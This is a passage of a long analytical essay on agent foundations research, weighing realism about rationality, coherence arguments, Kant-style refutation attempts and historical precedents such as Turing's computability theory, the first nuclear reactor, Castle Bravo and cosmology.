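The agreement that Dovetail sees between several lines of inquiry is stronger evidence if they were independent. The logicians started from different places, with tapes, substitutions and equations. Many accounts of agents start from the same picture, in which an agent receives observations from its environment and sends actions back, so they may agree because they share that picture rather than because of what agents are actually like.

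Some researchers may also have found the right concept but failed to persuade anyone else. *We are confused about agency* asks who the "we" in its title refers to. If it refers to humanity, the remedy may be education instead of research, but if it refers to the researchers themselves, the remedy is presumably more research.

The anonymous critic of Altair's essay suspects that computation is nearly unique. People formalised it beautifully but have failed with many other intuitive ideas, the critic argues, so comparing agency with computation assumes that agency will be one of the successes. "Nearly unique" is probably too strong. In the AXRP interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo also cites energy and information, and points out that people built the industrial revolution on energy before they had a precise concept of it. But nobody keeps a list of the ideas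 people failed to formalise, so it's hard to say how often such attempts succeed.

### Momentum and fitness

Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, was less hopeful in September 2018, when he wrote an essay that named the defenders' assumption "realism about rationality" and explained why he doubted it. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum, Ngo wrote, has a precise equation, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Ngo thought that no such equation exists, because fitness depends on practically everything about the organism and its surroundings.

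Ngo listed some beliefs that seem natural to such a realist: that there is an ideal decision theory, that advanced AI will very likely be an agent, and that contradictory preferences are really bad even where they do no visible harm. He did not claim that all of these were false. He was fairly optimistic about describing things mathematically in general, but less so about intelligence, because it is messy wherever anyone has seen it, in people, animals and neural networks.

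He also considered that human minds cope with tasks they did not evolve for, which Kosoy later took as a hint that some general guarantee exists. Ngo granted that this ability supports realism. But an animal can also thrive in an environment new to it, and this doesn't make fitness any easier to formalise.

A reader called Villiam answered with a story about two groups who want to know how the planets move. Group A insists that the rule is simple and proposes circles. Group B replies that nature always has exceptions and nobody will ever find a simple model. Group A is wrong about circles, but the people who eventually succeed are its descendants, because group B has no reason to keep looking. Ngo agreed about planets, but asked Villiam to imagine the same argument among sociologists who study happiness, or investors who want to know why some start-ups succeed. In those fields, he argued,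 group B can make progress by trying things out, while group A may spend years on elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications.

Neither example can show which group to join now. Everyone who hears the story knows that planets obey simple laws, and most people assume that start-ups don't, but the people who argued about intelligence in 2018 did not know whether it obeys simple laws.

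### What the two sides were arguing about

Some of the people the label was meant to describe did not accept it. Demski wrote that he did not think there was "a true rationality out there in the world". He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused about what people describe with words like "agency". Other participants doubted that a theory would be useful more than they doubted that one existed. One compared the field's researchers to biologists who want to understand fitness when the urgent question is how antidepressants work. Fitness may be fascinating, this participant argued, but it is better to give an animal the drug and watch what happens.

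In *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, Issa Rice (writing as riceissa, 2020) tried to find the point of disagreement by describing three possible cases for work on "highly reliable agent designs", MIRI's name for the disputed part of agent foundations. The cases differ in what the work would produce.

| What the research would produce | How it would help | A doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Less confusion about reasoning, perhaps without exact equations | Builders can predict, notice and fix safety problems | Rohin Shah: an imprecise theory cannot support conclusions about systems several steps away |
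| An exact theory from which people can build an agent from the ground up | Builders understand their design, and have a rough idea of how other agents behave | The theory may not exist, or may be too costly to apply |
| An exact theory that predicts the behaviour of any agent | People can analyse systems that someone else built by other methods | Kosoy: analysing arbitrary code is almost always intractable |

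Rice then combined the cases into one formula. The field deserves top priority if

$$A \land \big(B \lor (C \land D) \lor E\big)$$

where $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or". A is the claim that work on making machine-learning systems safe directly is not promising. B is that even an imprecise theory would help, C that people can find an exact theory of rationality, D that they can use it to align AI, and E that they can find an exact theory which predicts any agent.

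Ngo's essay attacked C. But if A and B are true, the whole formula is true whether or not C, D and E are, so someone can reject realism about rationality and still support the field. Ngo's reply came close to this position. He was "very excited" about conceptual work that aims at an imprecise theory, but doubted that precise technical research was the way to get one. He wanted the field to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic.

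Shah objects instead that other people have to build on a theory, in this case going from the theory of agents to machine learning and from there to the AI systems that people fear. He thinks an imprecise theory might support one such step, but errors make it useless after two. According to Rice's notes on the debate, *Something like realism about rationality*, Ngo may think that no mathematical theory of this kind exists, while Shah seems to think that having one would not help to align AI.

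David Manheim, who discussed the post with Rice, did not think that exact theories are exact at every level. Physicists can move from quantum theory to Newton's because they know how much accuracy they lose. Economists who start from psychology don't know how much accuracy they lose, so they may do better with a model of perfectly rational people, because they can at least begin to estimate the model's errors. Rice and Manheim turned the post into a paper in 2022.

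Defenders disagreed among themselves about the third case. Wentworth saw himself as working mainly towards a theory that can analyse any agent, and expected the problem to be solvable. Kosoy cited Rice's theorem (named after a different Rice). It shows that if a yes-or-no question about what a program computes has different answers for different programs, no program can answer it correctly for all of them. She thought theorists would have to assume something about how the agent was designed. This still allows a theory of a restricted class of agents, which might be enough.

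### Ngo's change of mind

Some weeks after Altair's essay appeared in August 2025, Ngo wrote in the comments that his position had changed "dramatically". He now basically endorsed something very close to realism about rationality, though he would have to reread his own post to say how close. He also thought people should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics. In the earlier debate, he had used sociologists as an example of people whom elegant equations would lead astray.

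When a reader asked for a write-up of the change, Ngo linked to the closest thing he had. His other writing gives some idea of his reasons. In the 2022 interview he already hoped that a precise concept of intelligence would eventually emerge, as it had for energy. By 2026 he held, in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, that "the principles of agency are scale-free", meaning that the same principles apply to agents of every size, from the parts of a mind to whole societies. If so, evidence from economics and politics can improve technical work on AI, and vice versa.

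Ngo plans to describe an intelligent agent through the interactions between its subagents, the smaller agents inside it. He hopes such a theory would solve the five-and-ten problem. One subagent would work out what follows from taking the five, and another what follows from taking the ten. The whole agent would choose correctly if the two reasoned about each other in the right way, which the theory would have to specify.

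This may explain why messiness no longer puts him off. A mind full of conflicting impulses seems hard to describe with a simple theory of single agents with single goals, but easier with a theory of how multiple agents combine into one, because conflict is part of what that theory describes.

Ngo also has a more practical motive for wanting a theory, though this doesn't make one more likely to exist. In his August 2024 essay *Defining alignment research*, he says a core barrier to making AI safe is that people cannot say many meaningful things about how neural networks function, and he wants support for research that explains them in a principled way.

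One LessWrong writer thinks a simple scale-free theory is bound to leave out what people care about. It might explain why ants in one colony cooperate, since they survive or die out together, or why a company plans ten years ahead if no rival could bankrupt it sooner. But it would not explain how millions of people form a country and start a space programme. Ngo has not published a result that answers this. His reversal is some evidence against the objections, because he knew them well and came to find them unconvincing, but the evidence he points to is mostly a research programme that has not yet achieved its aims.

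### A sure loss in three swaps

The best-known attempt to prove that all capable agents have something simple in common is the coherence argument. Suppose an agent owns A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader charges $1 for each swap, and the agent likes every swap enough to pay.

| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $1 |
| 2 | C | B | $2 |
| 3 | B | A | $3 |

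After three swaps the agent owns A again and has lost $3, and after 300 swaps it would have lost $300. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* describes such an agent as following a dominated strategy, which means that some other strategy never does worse and in at least one situation certainly does better. Here the agent could have kept A.

No numbers assigned to A, B and C can fit these preferences. If $u$ measures how much the agent values each thing, then $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$, which would make A worth more than itself. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles obey a few rules, including one that excludes such circles, then the agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

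This seems to lead almost directly to a simple theory of agency. No agent wants to lose money for nothing, whatever else it wants, so all capable agents should come to obey the rules and maximise expected utility, whatever they are made of. This result would then do for agency what the equivalence proofs did for computation.

### What the argument leaves out

The agent could refuse a trade. Suppose it keeps its circular preferences but adds a rule never to accept anything it ranks below something it has already owned. It pays $1 to swap A for C, which it likes better. The trader then offers B. The agent prefers B to C, but it declines because it used to own A, which it prefers to B. It ends up with C and $1 less, and it prefers this to where it began. Exploiting the agent also requires a trader who knows its preferences and keeps coming back.

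The 2023 LessWrong post "There are no coherence theorems" makes a similar point about preferences with gaps. The theorems that people usually cite assume that an agent can compare any two options, and do not show that an agent who can't will suffer a sure loss. An agent might have no preference between a painting and a violin, and still have none when a dollar is added to the painting. It then doesn't regard the painting and the violin as exactly equal, so no utility function fits its preferences. A trader might get it to swap the painting and a dollar for the violin, and then the violin for the painting alone. But if the agent never accepts an option that it ranks below one it has turned down, it keeps the violin and the trader gains nothing.

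A defender can answer that these agents no longer act on their preferences between things. What they choose depends on what they owned before, and if we count the whole history as the thing they care about, they may be perfectly consistent. The trouble with this answer is that it saves too much. We can take any behaviour at all and define

$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h \text{ is the history that the agent brings about} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

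By this standard, even the agent that lost $3 was maximising utility, since it brought about the one history with a value of 1. We can always assign values to histories in this way, even though no values for A, B and C fit the agent's preferences.

Shah's objection starts from the fact that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Since not all behaviour is directed at a goal, maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts this and grants that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls the argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

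Several people have tried to restore the connection by restricting which utility functions count. One proposal allows only functions that depend on the state of the world, not on how it came about. Another allows only simple ones. A utility function that singles out one history of 1,000 yes-or-no choices takes about 1,000 bits to describe, as many as a plain list of the choices, so it explains nothing. "Win at chess" is much shorter than a list of the moves it predicts. On this approach, a system is goal-directed to the extent that a goal describes its behaviour more briefly than a list does, which is close to Levin's test of efficient prediction. These two accounts of agency therefore begin to converge, though they treat agency as a matter of degree, which someone has to determine by observing the system's behaviour.

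In discussion, Shah accepted that the claim has some content if we also know what a system would have done in other circumstances. But he maintained that coherence arguments do not imply danger from AI without further assumptions about the world or about which utility functions are likely.

Grace (2021) argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* for a weaker conclusion than the one Shah attacked. Whatever an agent cares about, it does best to give those things consistent values, so an incoherent agent has a reason to change. For example, an agent that notices it has paid $3 for nothing may revise its preferences. A reader replied that better evidence for such a force would not be enough without a definition of goal-directedness that doesn't apply to everything.

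The anonymous critic returned to Altair's claim that researchers already have the information they need. The critic had once posted a question about what coherence arguments prove, and asked Altair whether he had a complete answer that required no new data. Much of the progress on that question has come from counterexamples worked out on paper, which supports Altair's claim. But no theorem about preferences can settle whether real AI systems have simple goals.

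### An attempt at refutation

*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* borrows a method from Immanuel Kant to determine in advance whether any definition of agency could support a theory. Kant held that there are only three ways to define God by reason alone. One can define God as the set of all logical predicates, without assuming any universe; as the cause of some universe assumed to exist; or as the purpose of our own universe, based on its apparent order. He argued that none of these definitions has enough content for a proof that God exists, and concluded that people should stop looking for one. The paper sets aside the theology and uses only the plan of the argument, which is to list every level at which someone could define a concept and then show that each contains too little.

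The post does this for computation, with four levels from pure mathematics down to particular machines. A reader can try applying the same levels to agency.

| Level | Computation | A possible counterpart for agency | How much content it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics alone | What a Turing machine can produce | A system that maximises some utility function | None without a further restriction, since every system qualifies |
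| Mathematics with limited resources | Complexity classes, which sort problems by the resources they need | A system with a short description that does well in many environments | Enough to exclude a giant look-up table, but nobody has proved that it implies a world model or goals |
| General facts about our universe | What is feasible here | A system that can learn and plan in worlds that are learnable in the way ours is | Possibly a lot, once someone says exactly what makes our world learnable |
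| Particular things | What chips or neurons do | People, companies, language models | A great deal, but little of it general |

For computation, the top level is enough for the equivalence proofs, and each lower level adds detail without making the higher ones false. For agency, the most familiar top-level definition is empty, and the more promising definitions are at lower levels, which include resource limits or facts about the world. This is a problem for anyone who hopes for a theory of agency as free of assumptions about the world as computability theory. It is less of a problem for Kosoy, who expects to need some facts about the world anyway.

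The author recommends working out where a theory belongs by asking how different a universe could be before the theory stopped working, for example whether it would still hold with other laws of physics but the same mathematics. Different parts of a solution may belong to different levels. Decision theory, for instance, might be more abstract than the theory of learning. But the author thinks it very implausible that anyone could solve a single part by mixing concepts from three levels.

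None of this is a refutation yet, because the table tests one definition per level and a better one may exist at any level. Kant claimed that his list was complete, and the argument fails if it isn't. The author admits that the post's list of relevant concepts is far from complete, and that it is unclear how anyone would become satisfied that it was complete.

### Minds that start out as a mess

Even a successful theory might describe only ideal agents, and the first powerful AI systems may be nothing like them. Nate Soares of MIRI, who is sympathetic to the field, expects the first artificial minds to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" by default, with no clearly separate goal that the rest of the mind serves. Such a mind's eventual behavior would depend on the details of how it reflects on its internal conflicts and resolves them.

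The agent with circular preferences shows why those details matter. It can become consistent by reversing any one of its three preferences.

| Preference it reverses | Resulting order | What it wants most |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | A |
| A over B | B, C, A | B |
| B over C | C, A, B | C |

A coherence argument gives the agent a reason to end up in some row of this table, but not in any particular one. To know what the agent will pursue, we have to know how it resolves the conflict. With three options there are three simple repairs, and a mind with thousands of conflicting impulses would have vastly more.

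The anonymous critic quotes Soares against Altair. One defender of theory answers that a correct account of powerful agents should fit AI systems better as they become more capable, because they would be getting closer to what it describes. By 2020 Ngo himself thought the real disagreement behind his essay was about how much people can learn about the AI systems that worry them from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. They can learn a lot from it if systems stop being messy before they become dangerous, but if systems are dangerous while still messy, people also need a theory of how messy systems change.

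### Agents that people have to simulate

In his comment under *Agent foundations*, Bagiński bases his comparison of agents with complex systems on behaviour that is not "computationally reducible". The only way to find out what such a system will do is to run it or watch it.

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a simple case. It takes place on a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules fit in two lines, yet one pattern of five live cells, the R-pentomino, takes 1,103 steps to settle down. People learned that number by running the rules. They have also proved that the Game of Life can imitate any Turing machine, so no general method can predict the fate of every pattern.

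So the precedent of computation gives some support to both sides. Computation has a simple theory, which includes proofs that, for many questions about programs, no general method gives the answer in every case. A theory of agents might likewise define agency exactly and establish some laws for all agents, yet engineers might still have to run a given system to find out what it does. That would support Altair's view that researchers can find the concepts by thinking, as well as the critics' view that this is not enough to predict what a machine will do.

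Bagiński also suggests that the theory people need to understand agents may not be a theory of agents. It might be about something broader, such as adaptation or powerful optimization. Or it might introduce concepts that cut across the everyday notion of an agent and largely do away with it, in which case rival definitions of "agent" may never converge, however good the theory is.

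## What the examples from the history of science show

Both sides also argue from the history of science. In *Agent foundations*, Altair cites cases where people understood something before building it, or without being able to experiment on it: Alan Turing's theory of computation, the first programming languages, quantum computing, cosmology and the first nuclear reactions. His critics respond by citing string theory and elegant theories that came to nothing.

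These cases are hard to compare because experiments and observations serve different purposes. They can reveal a problem, as when astronomers found that Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain. They can also rule out rival theories that otherwise look just as good, or confirm a theory that researchers have already chosen. Altair denies only that new experiments would help him find the right theory, so a precedent supports him most if people chose the right theory without new observations.

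### Turing and Hilbert's decision problem

Altair writes that Turing wanted to understand computation in 1936 so that people could build better computers, and that he was not doing pure mathematics for its own sake. Two readers, gjm and dsj, doubted this. dsj remembered from Andrew Hodges's biography of Turing that his theory of computation was a tool for solving a problem in pure mathematics. Altair replied that he was not very confident of his version.

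*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) answers a question from the mathematician David Hilbert, known by the German word for "decision problem". Hilbert wanted to know whether a general method could determine, for any statement in a certain system of logic, whether it has a proof. Max Newman, whose Cambridge course introduced Turing to the subject in 1935, later recalled in *Communications of the ACM* that he had described such methods as purely mechanical and "may even have said a machine can do it".

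Proving that no method exists requires a definition of what counts as a method. Turing defined a method as anything that a Turing machine can do. He proved that no such machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a 0. A solution to Hilbert's problem would have made this possible, so there is no solution. In *Computable Numbers and the Turing Machine, 1936*, a page of The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, Hodges adds that economic motives played no part and that Turing did not intend the machine as a blueprint for practical equipment.

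Altair also says that Turing had considerable experience with computers, but in Turing's paper "the computer" is a person who calculates with pencil and paper. The best evidence for Altair's version is Newman's obituary in The Times, *Alan Turing*. It calls the machine "entirely theoretical in purpose" but adds that Turing was already interested in building one. The historian Thomas Haigh gives this little weight in *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer* (2014), a column for *Communications of the ACM*, because Newman, Turing's former lecturer, was remembering the 1930s long after real computers existed.

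Turing found his definition of computability by imagining a person doing sums on squared paper and leaving out whatever the person could do without. A single strip of squares can replace the page. A finite set of symbols is enough, because some members of an infinite set would look almost identical. The person can take in only a few squares at once. Turing says this agrees with experience, since nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. The person also needs only a finite number of states of mind, and could replace even these by writing a note after each step on how to continue. After these simplifications, a Turing machine can do everything the person does.

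Turing admitted that all arguments for his definition of computability are "appeals to intuition" and therefore rather unsatisfactory as mathematics. As Hodges observes, he had gone outside pure mathematics. He was describing a real activity, human calculation, and relied on experience that any schoolchild has. The correction about his motive therefore does little harm to Altair's case, because Turing still chose the right theory without a new observation, which is what Altair hopes to do for agents.

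The correction does make the example less useful in another way. Turing was not trying to make a future technology safe, or even possible, so his success doesn't show that people can deliberately produce a theory they will soon need. He also worked on a problem that someone else had stated precisely, and he could tell when he had solved it, whereas Altair's agent structure problem still lacks a definition of its main term.

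Altair thinks that people in the time of Charles Babbage, who designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s, could have worked out the theory of computation if they had needed it to save the world. This may be true, since people had watched one another calculate for thousands of years and Turing's insight did not require transistors. But the same history shows that people can have all the information they need for a very long time before anyone uses it.

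Historians also disagree about how much the theory helped people build computers. Copeland and Proudfoot, in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, trace the basic idea of the modern machine to Turing. Haigh finds that the computer builders of the 1940s rarely mentioned Turing's theory in their writing. Their most influential design was a 1945 report by John von Neumann, who knew Turing's paper, but Haigh thinks the report would have been essentially the same without it. The builders' main difficulty was getting large, fast memories to work reliably. Computer scientists adopted Turing's paper as a foundation only in the 1950s, when they wanted a body of theory to make their new discipline respectable.

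If Haigh is right, people built the machines first and found the theory useful afterwards. Altair needs the opposite order, because he wants engineers to use a theory of agents while designing the first powerful ones.

### Theories that came before their machines

Altair finds it noteworthy that people deliberately invented the first Turing-complete programming languages before they built Turing-complete computers. A language or machine is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, ignoring memory limits. Whether Altair is right depends on how strictly we define "language" and "computer".

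If any exact notation for computations counts as a programming language, the languages came before the computers. Alonzo Church's lambda calculus and Alan Turing's instruction tables for his machines both existed on paper by 1936. One of Turing's tables describes a universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine and does what that machine would do. But Church and Turing were answering questions in logic, and neither was deliberately inventing a language for programmers.

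Plankalkül, by the German engineer Konrad Zuse, is an early candidate for a programming language if such a language has to be meant for instructing computers. *Comparative Studies of Programming Languages* (2010), a set of course notes, dates its design to 1943–45, with some surviving notes from 1941. Zuse had already built a mechanical computer in his parents' living room between 1936 and 1938, according to *The Z1* (2014). *The Reconstructions of Konrad Zuse's Z3 Computer* (Rojas, 2026) says he completed his Z3 in 1941. Plankalkül had no compiler, a program that translates such a language into instructions for a machine, until 1998.

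It is also unclear which computer was the first Turing-complete one. The Z3 read fixed sequences of arithmetical operations from a punched tape and had no instruction for choosing between two courses of action. Rojas (1997), in *How to Make Zuse's Z3 a Universal Computer*, showed that a programmer could express such choices as arithmetic. The Z3 could then simulate any Turing machine with a tape of limited length, though the program would be vastly longer. By that generous standard, a Turing-complete computer existed before Zuse designed his language. By the stricter standard of Cooper (2015), in *The Machine as Data*, Zuse's machine, the British Colossus and the American ENIAC all had the necessary technology, but none was quite set up to be universal. Colossus was built to break codes and ENIAC to help aim guns.

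Altair's claim is true of the notations that logicians invented for purposes other than programming. But the language invented for programming came from a man who had been building computers for years, which is closer to what the critics recommend.

Altair's example of quantum computers is stronger. These machines use the behaviour of very small systems to do some calculations faster than ordinary computers can. The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook dates the theory to the 1980s, and experimenters first ran a quantum algorithm in 1998, on a machine with two quantum bits. The theorists could predict what such machines would do because they started from quantum mechanics, which physicists had developed to explain puzzling measurements and then tested for half a century.

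This matches Altair's argument that people already know the laws that govern AI and have to work out their consequences. But quantum theorists could also say exactly what state a machine was in and what would count as a correct answer. Researchers in agent foundations know the mathematics of computation equally well but cannot yet say which computations are agents.

### The first reactor and the first bomb

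According to Altair, nuclear physicists got the first nuclear reactions and detonations "(mostly) right on the first try". This is his most important example, because his case for theory rests on the fear that people will get only one try with powerful AI.

The first nuclear reactor worked the first time Enrico Fermi's group started it, in Chicago on 2 December 1942. It was a "pile" of graphite blocks and uranium, in which neutrons split uranium atoms, which released more neutrons. But the group had already built a series of smaller piles that could not sustain a chain reaction, and had measured how neutrons behaved in them.

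A simplified calculation shows why these piles were so informative. Let $k$ be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If $k$ is less than 1, every chain of reactions dies out, and a single neutron from outside produces a total of

$$M = 1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

neutrons. For $k = 0.5$ the total is 2, for $k = 0.9$ it is 10, and for $k = 0.99$ it is 100. The reaction sustains itself when $k$ reaches 1, where $1/M$ falls to zero. Physicists can therefore add material to a pile, measure the neutrons after each layer, plot $1/M$ and see roughly where the line will reach zero, while the pile is still safe. Fermi's group took measurements of this kind as the final pile grew, and knew approximately which layer would start the reaction.

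The first self-sustaining nuclear reaction came after many trials just below the threshold. These trials were evidence of what would happen above the threshold because a pile just below it obeys the same equation as one just above it. Nobody knows whether AI systems are similar in this respect. Altair implies that they are not when he claims that present models do not show the phenomenon he studies.

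The bomb also depended on measurements that theory could not have replaced. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) describes how wartime physicists measured cross sections, which express how likely a neutron is to cause a given reaction. In 1944 a Los Alamos team found that lithium-6 reacts especially readily with neutrons of about 280 thousand electronvolts (the modern figure is 239 thousand), which nobody had known when the laboratory began work in 1943. Also in 1944, measurements on plutonium from a reactor showed that too many of its atoms split spontaneously for the simple gun-like bomb the laboratory had planned. Los Alamos stopped pursuing that design for its plutonium bomb and turned to one that uses explosives to squeeze a ball of the metal.

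The laboratory tested the new design in the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945. The bomb worked, but scientists had been very unsure how powerful it would be. In a betting pool before the test, J. Robert Oppenheimer guessed the equivalent of 300 tons of TNT and Edward Teller guessed 45,000. The actual yield is usually estimated at about 21,000 tons. "Mostly right" is a fair description if the question was whether the device would explode, but guesses that differed by a factor of 150 would have been little help to someone who needed to know how large the explosion would be.

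### Castle Bravo and a mistaken explanation

Nuclear physicists did worse at predicting the yield of Castle Bravo, the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with solid fuel, carried out on 1 March 1954. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the predicted yield as five to six million tons of TNT. The actual yield was 15 million tons, and radioactive fallout came down on inhabited islands.

The usual explanation is that the bomb's designers overlooked a reaction in its fuel, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. When neutrons hit lithium-6, they make tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Most of the lithium in the bomb was the other natural kind, lithium-7, and fast neutrons can make tritium from that as well. This story appears in popular histories and in internal documents at Los Alamos.

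The measurements make this account sound convincing. A paper published on the day of the test gave one route from lithium-7 to tritium a cross section of about 50 millibarns. In July, Los Alamos estimated the cross section at 325 millibarns, give or take 75, which is close to today's value of 302. The designers had not studied the reaction in detail.

Yet Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, say the explanation is false. In simulations they ran with the laboratory's modern computer codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. At their request, colleagues at the Livermore laboratory checked this independently and got a similar result. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, but think nobody may ever fully know the cause.

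Altair's critics can point out that these physicists had a decade of measurements and data from several earlier explosions, yet their prediction for a new kind of bomb was off by a factor of more than two. Theorists without such data should expect to do worse. But the test showed only that the prediction was wrong, not why. People repeated a plausible explanation for about 70 years before someone did the calculation, so the critics' remedy also needs good theory.

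### Observing the universe without experimenting on it

Altair's cosmology example is accurate as he states it. Cosmologists have a precise theory of the early universe even though they can't intervene in it. But they have observed a great deal, and their observations did all three jobs.

In 1917 Albert Einstein assumed that the universe stays the same size, which seemed obvious at the time, and added a term to his equations to allow it. By 1929 measurements of distant galaxies showed that the universe is expanding. Einstein had reached the wrong model by applying excellent mathematics to an assumption drawn from ordinary experience.

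Cosmologists then had to choose between two rival theories. In one, the universe began in a hot, dense state. In the other, the steady-state theory, it has always looked much the same, because new matter appears as the old matter spreads out. In 1948 Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman calculated that a hot beginning would have left faint radiation everywhere, at about 5 degrees above absolute zero. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, who had not been looking for this radiation, reported noise in their radio antenna that came from every direction and corresponded to about 3.5 degrees. (Later instruments give 2.7.) Most cosmologists soon abandoned the steady-state theory, which many had found more elegant.

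Cosmology therefore shows that a science can do without intervention, which answers critics who think that only laboratory experiments count. It does not support the idea that researchers can choose between theories without new observations. A theorist of agents following the cosmologists would look for a faint trace that one theory of agency predicts and its rivals do not.

### The comparison with string theory

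Nate Showell also takes his precedent from physics, adapting the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's criticism of string theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings and tries to unite gravity with the other forces. On this view, string theorists escape experimental tests by choosing a subject whose distinctive effects appear at distances far too small to observe or in the first moments of the universe. Showell thinks that researchers in agent foundations do the same by studying idealised superintelligent systems. In his view, string theorists use known particles mainly as targets to fit their models to, and agent foundations researchers use humans and present AI systems in the same way. He adds that early computer scientists could at least expect to run experiments later.

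Altair replies that he wants a theory with testable predictions. This distinguishes him from a theorist who has given up on tests, but it is an aim, and string theorists also hoped for predictions.

The readers who went on to argue about string theory drew a more useful distinction. One defended it because it accounts for everything physicists observe. Another replied that a huge number of string theories seem to do that, with no way to find the right one. Mitchell Porter corrected both. Many versions contain the known particles, but they usually also contain particles nobody has seen, and the real test is whether they give the right values for quantities such as particle masses. Those values are hard to calculate, though methods are improving.

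A string theorist thus has a list of measured numbers and could check a version of the theory against them without a new accelerator. Einstein's theory of gravity passed a similar test in 1915, when it yielded the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades. This is the best precedent for Altair's view that researchers can lack understanding rather than data. The test worked because the old observation was exact and Einstein had not adjusted anything to fit it. Theorists of agents have plenty of old observations but few exact ones, so a wrong theory can often be made to agree with them.

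### Whether only the successes are remembered

The anonymous critic argued that approaches that ignore experiment "almost universally fail". aysja disagreed and listed foundational ideas that came from philosophical or mathematical thinking. They include Einstein's thought experiments on relativity, several of Galileo's concepts, formal logic, information theory, Landauer's limit, Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material is an "aperiodic crystal", and Turing machines.

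The critic had already warned against such lists, because people hear the interesting stories about mathematics that later proved useful and never hear about the rest. The critic thinks readers of Eugene Wigner's essay on the "unreasonable effectiveness" of mathematics come away believing that elegance predicts usefulness, when the vast majority of pure mathematics will never have a practical use. The story that Einstein would have felt sorry for God if the 1919 eclipse measurements had contradicted general relativity is also only one example, and it comes from physics, which may be a poor guide to other subjects.

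This objection is sound. A list of ten successes could have come from 20 attempts or from 20,000. But, as aysja points out, a success rate leaves out how much each success is worth. Suppose that one theory in 1,000 succeeds and brings 10,000 units of progress, while one experiment in ten succeeds and brings 20. The average theory is then worth 10 units and the average experiment 2. If only one theory in 10,000 succeeds, the average theory is worth 1 unit, less than the average experiment. Nobody has counted the failures, so we can't tell from history which case we are in.

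The critic also replies that the ideas on aysja's list succeeded only because scientists later tested them, corrected their flaws and threw out the mistaken ones. This is largely true of the physics and biology. Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity started partly from failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion through space. His later theory of gravity predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian figure, and the eclipse expeditions of 1919 measured about 1.6 and 2.0. Schrödinger reasoned from experiments on mutations caused by X-rays, and biologists needed X-ray images and chemical data to find the structure of DNA.

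Landauer's limit is a better case for aysja. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

of heat, where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is a constant of nature. At room temperature this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, far too little for anyone to measure at the time. Experimenters first tested it directly in 2012, with a microscopic bead that they moved between two positions. For half a century, physicists had relied on an argument. Landauer built the argument on the laws of heat, however, which other people had tested thoroughly.

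The reply fails for logic and computation. Logicians accepted Turing's definition because of his analysis and because it agreed with the other definitions, and no laboratory result corrected it. People in these fields can also discover serious mistakes by thinking. Gottlob Frege spent years on a system of logic meant to support all of arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell sent him a short proof that it contained a contradiction. So the critic is wrong that work without experiments always fails, but the clear exceptions are all formal subjects.

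### Which jobs experiment did in each case

| Case | Did observation supply the problem? | Did it help to choose the theory? | Did it confirm the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computability | No, the problem came from logic | Only everyday experience of people calculating | The theorems did not need it |
| Quantum computing | Yes, through quantum mechanics | Yes, through quantum mechanics | Yes, on small machines |
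| First reactor | Yes, chemists discovered fission in 1938 | Yes, with measurements and trial piles | Yes, in 1942 |
| Trinity | Yes | Yes, it ruled out a gun-type plutonium bomb | Yes, though the yield had been very uncertain |
| Castle Bravo | Yes | Yes, but the calculations had some unknown fault | No, the yield was more than twice the prediction |
| Cosmology | Yes | Yes, it ruled out a steady state | Yes, in 1965 and since |
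| Relativity | Yes | Partly, through known facts such as Mercury's orbit | Yes, from 1919 |
| Landauer's limit | Only indirectly | Only through the tested laws of heat | Yes, after about 50 years |
| String theory | Partly, since it tries to join two tested theories | Not so far | Not so far |
| Agent foundations, as Altair describes it | Yes, everyday experience of agents | He expects to need nothing new | He expects to apply the theory later |

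Altair's plan most resembles computability and Landauer's limit, where people chose a theory by thinking and found out later how it applied to machines. Landauer could rely on well-tested laws about what he was studying, but nobody has such laws for agents. That leaves computability as the only close precedent. Turing could see nearly everything his definition had to cover, because a person who calculates by rule can state the rule, show each step on paper and say when the work is finished. People cannot describe how they form their aims or weigh one against another in nearly that much detail.

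## Whether present AI systems can test the theory

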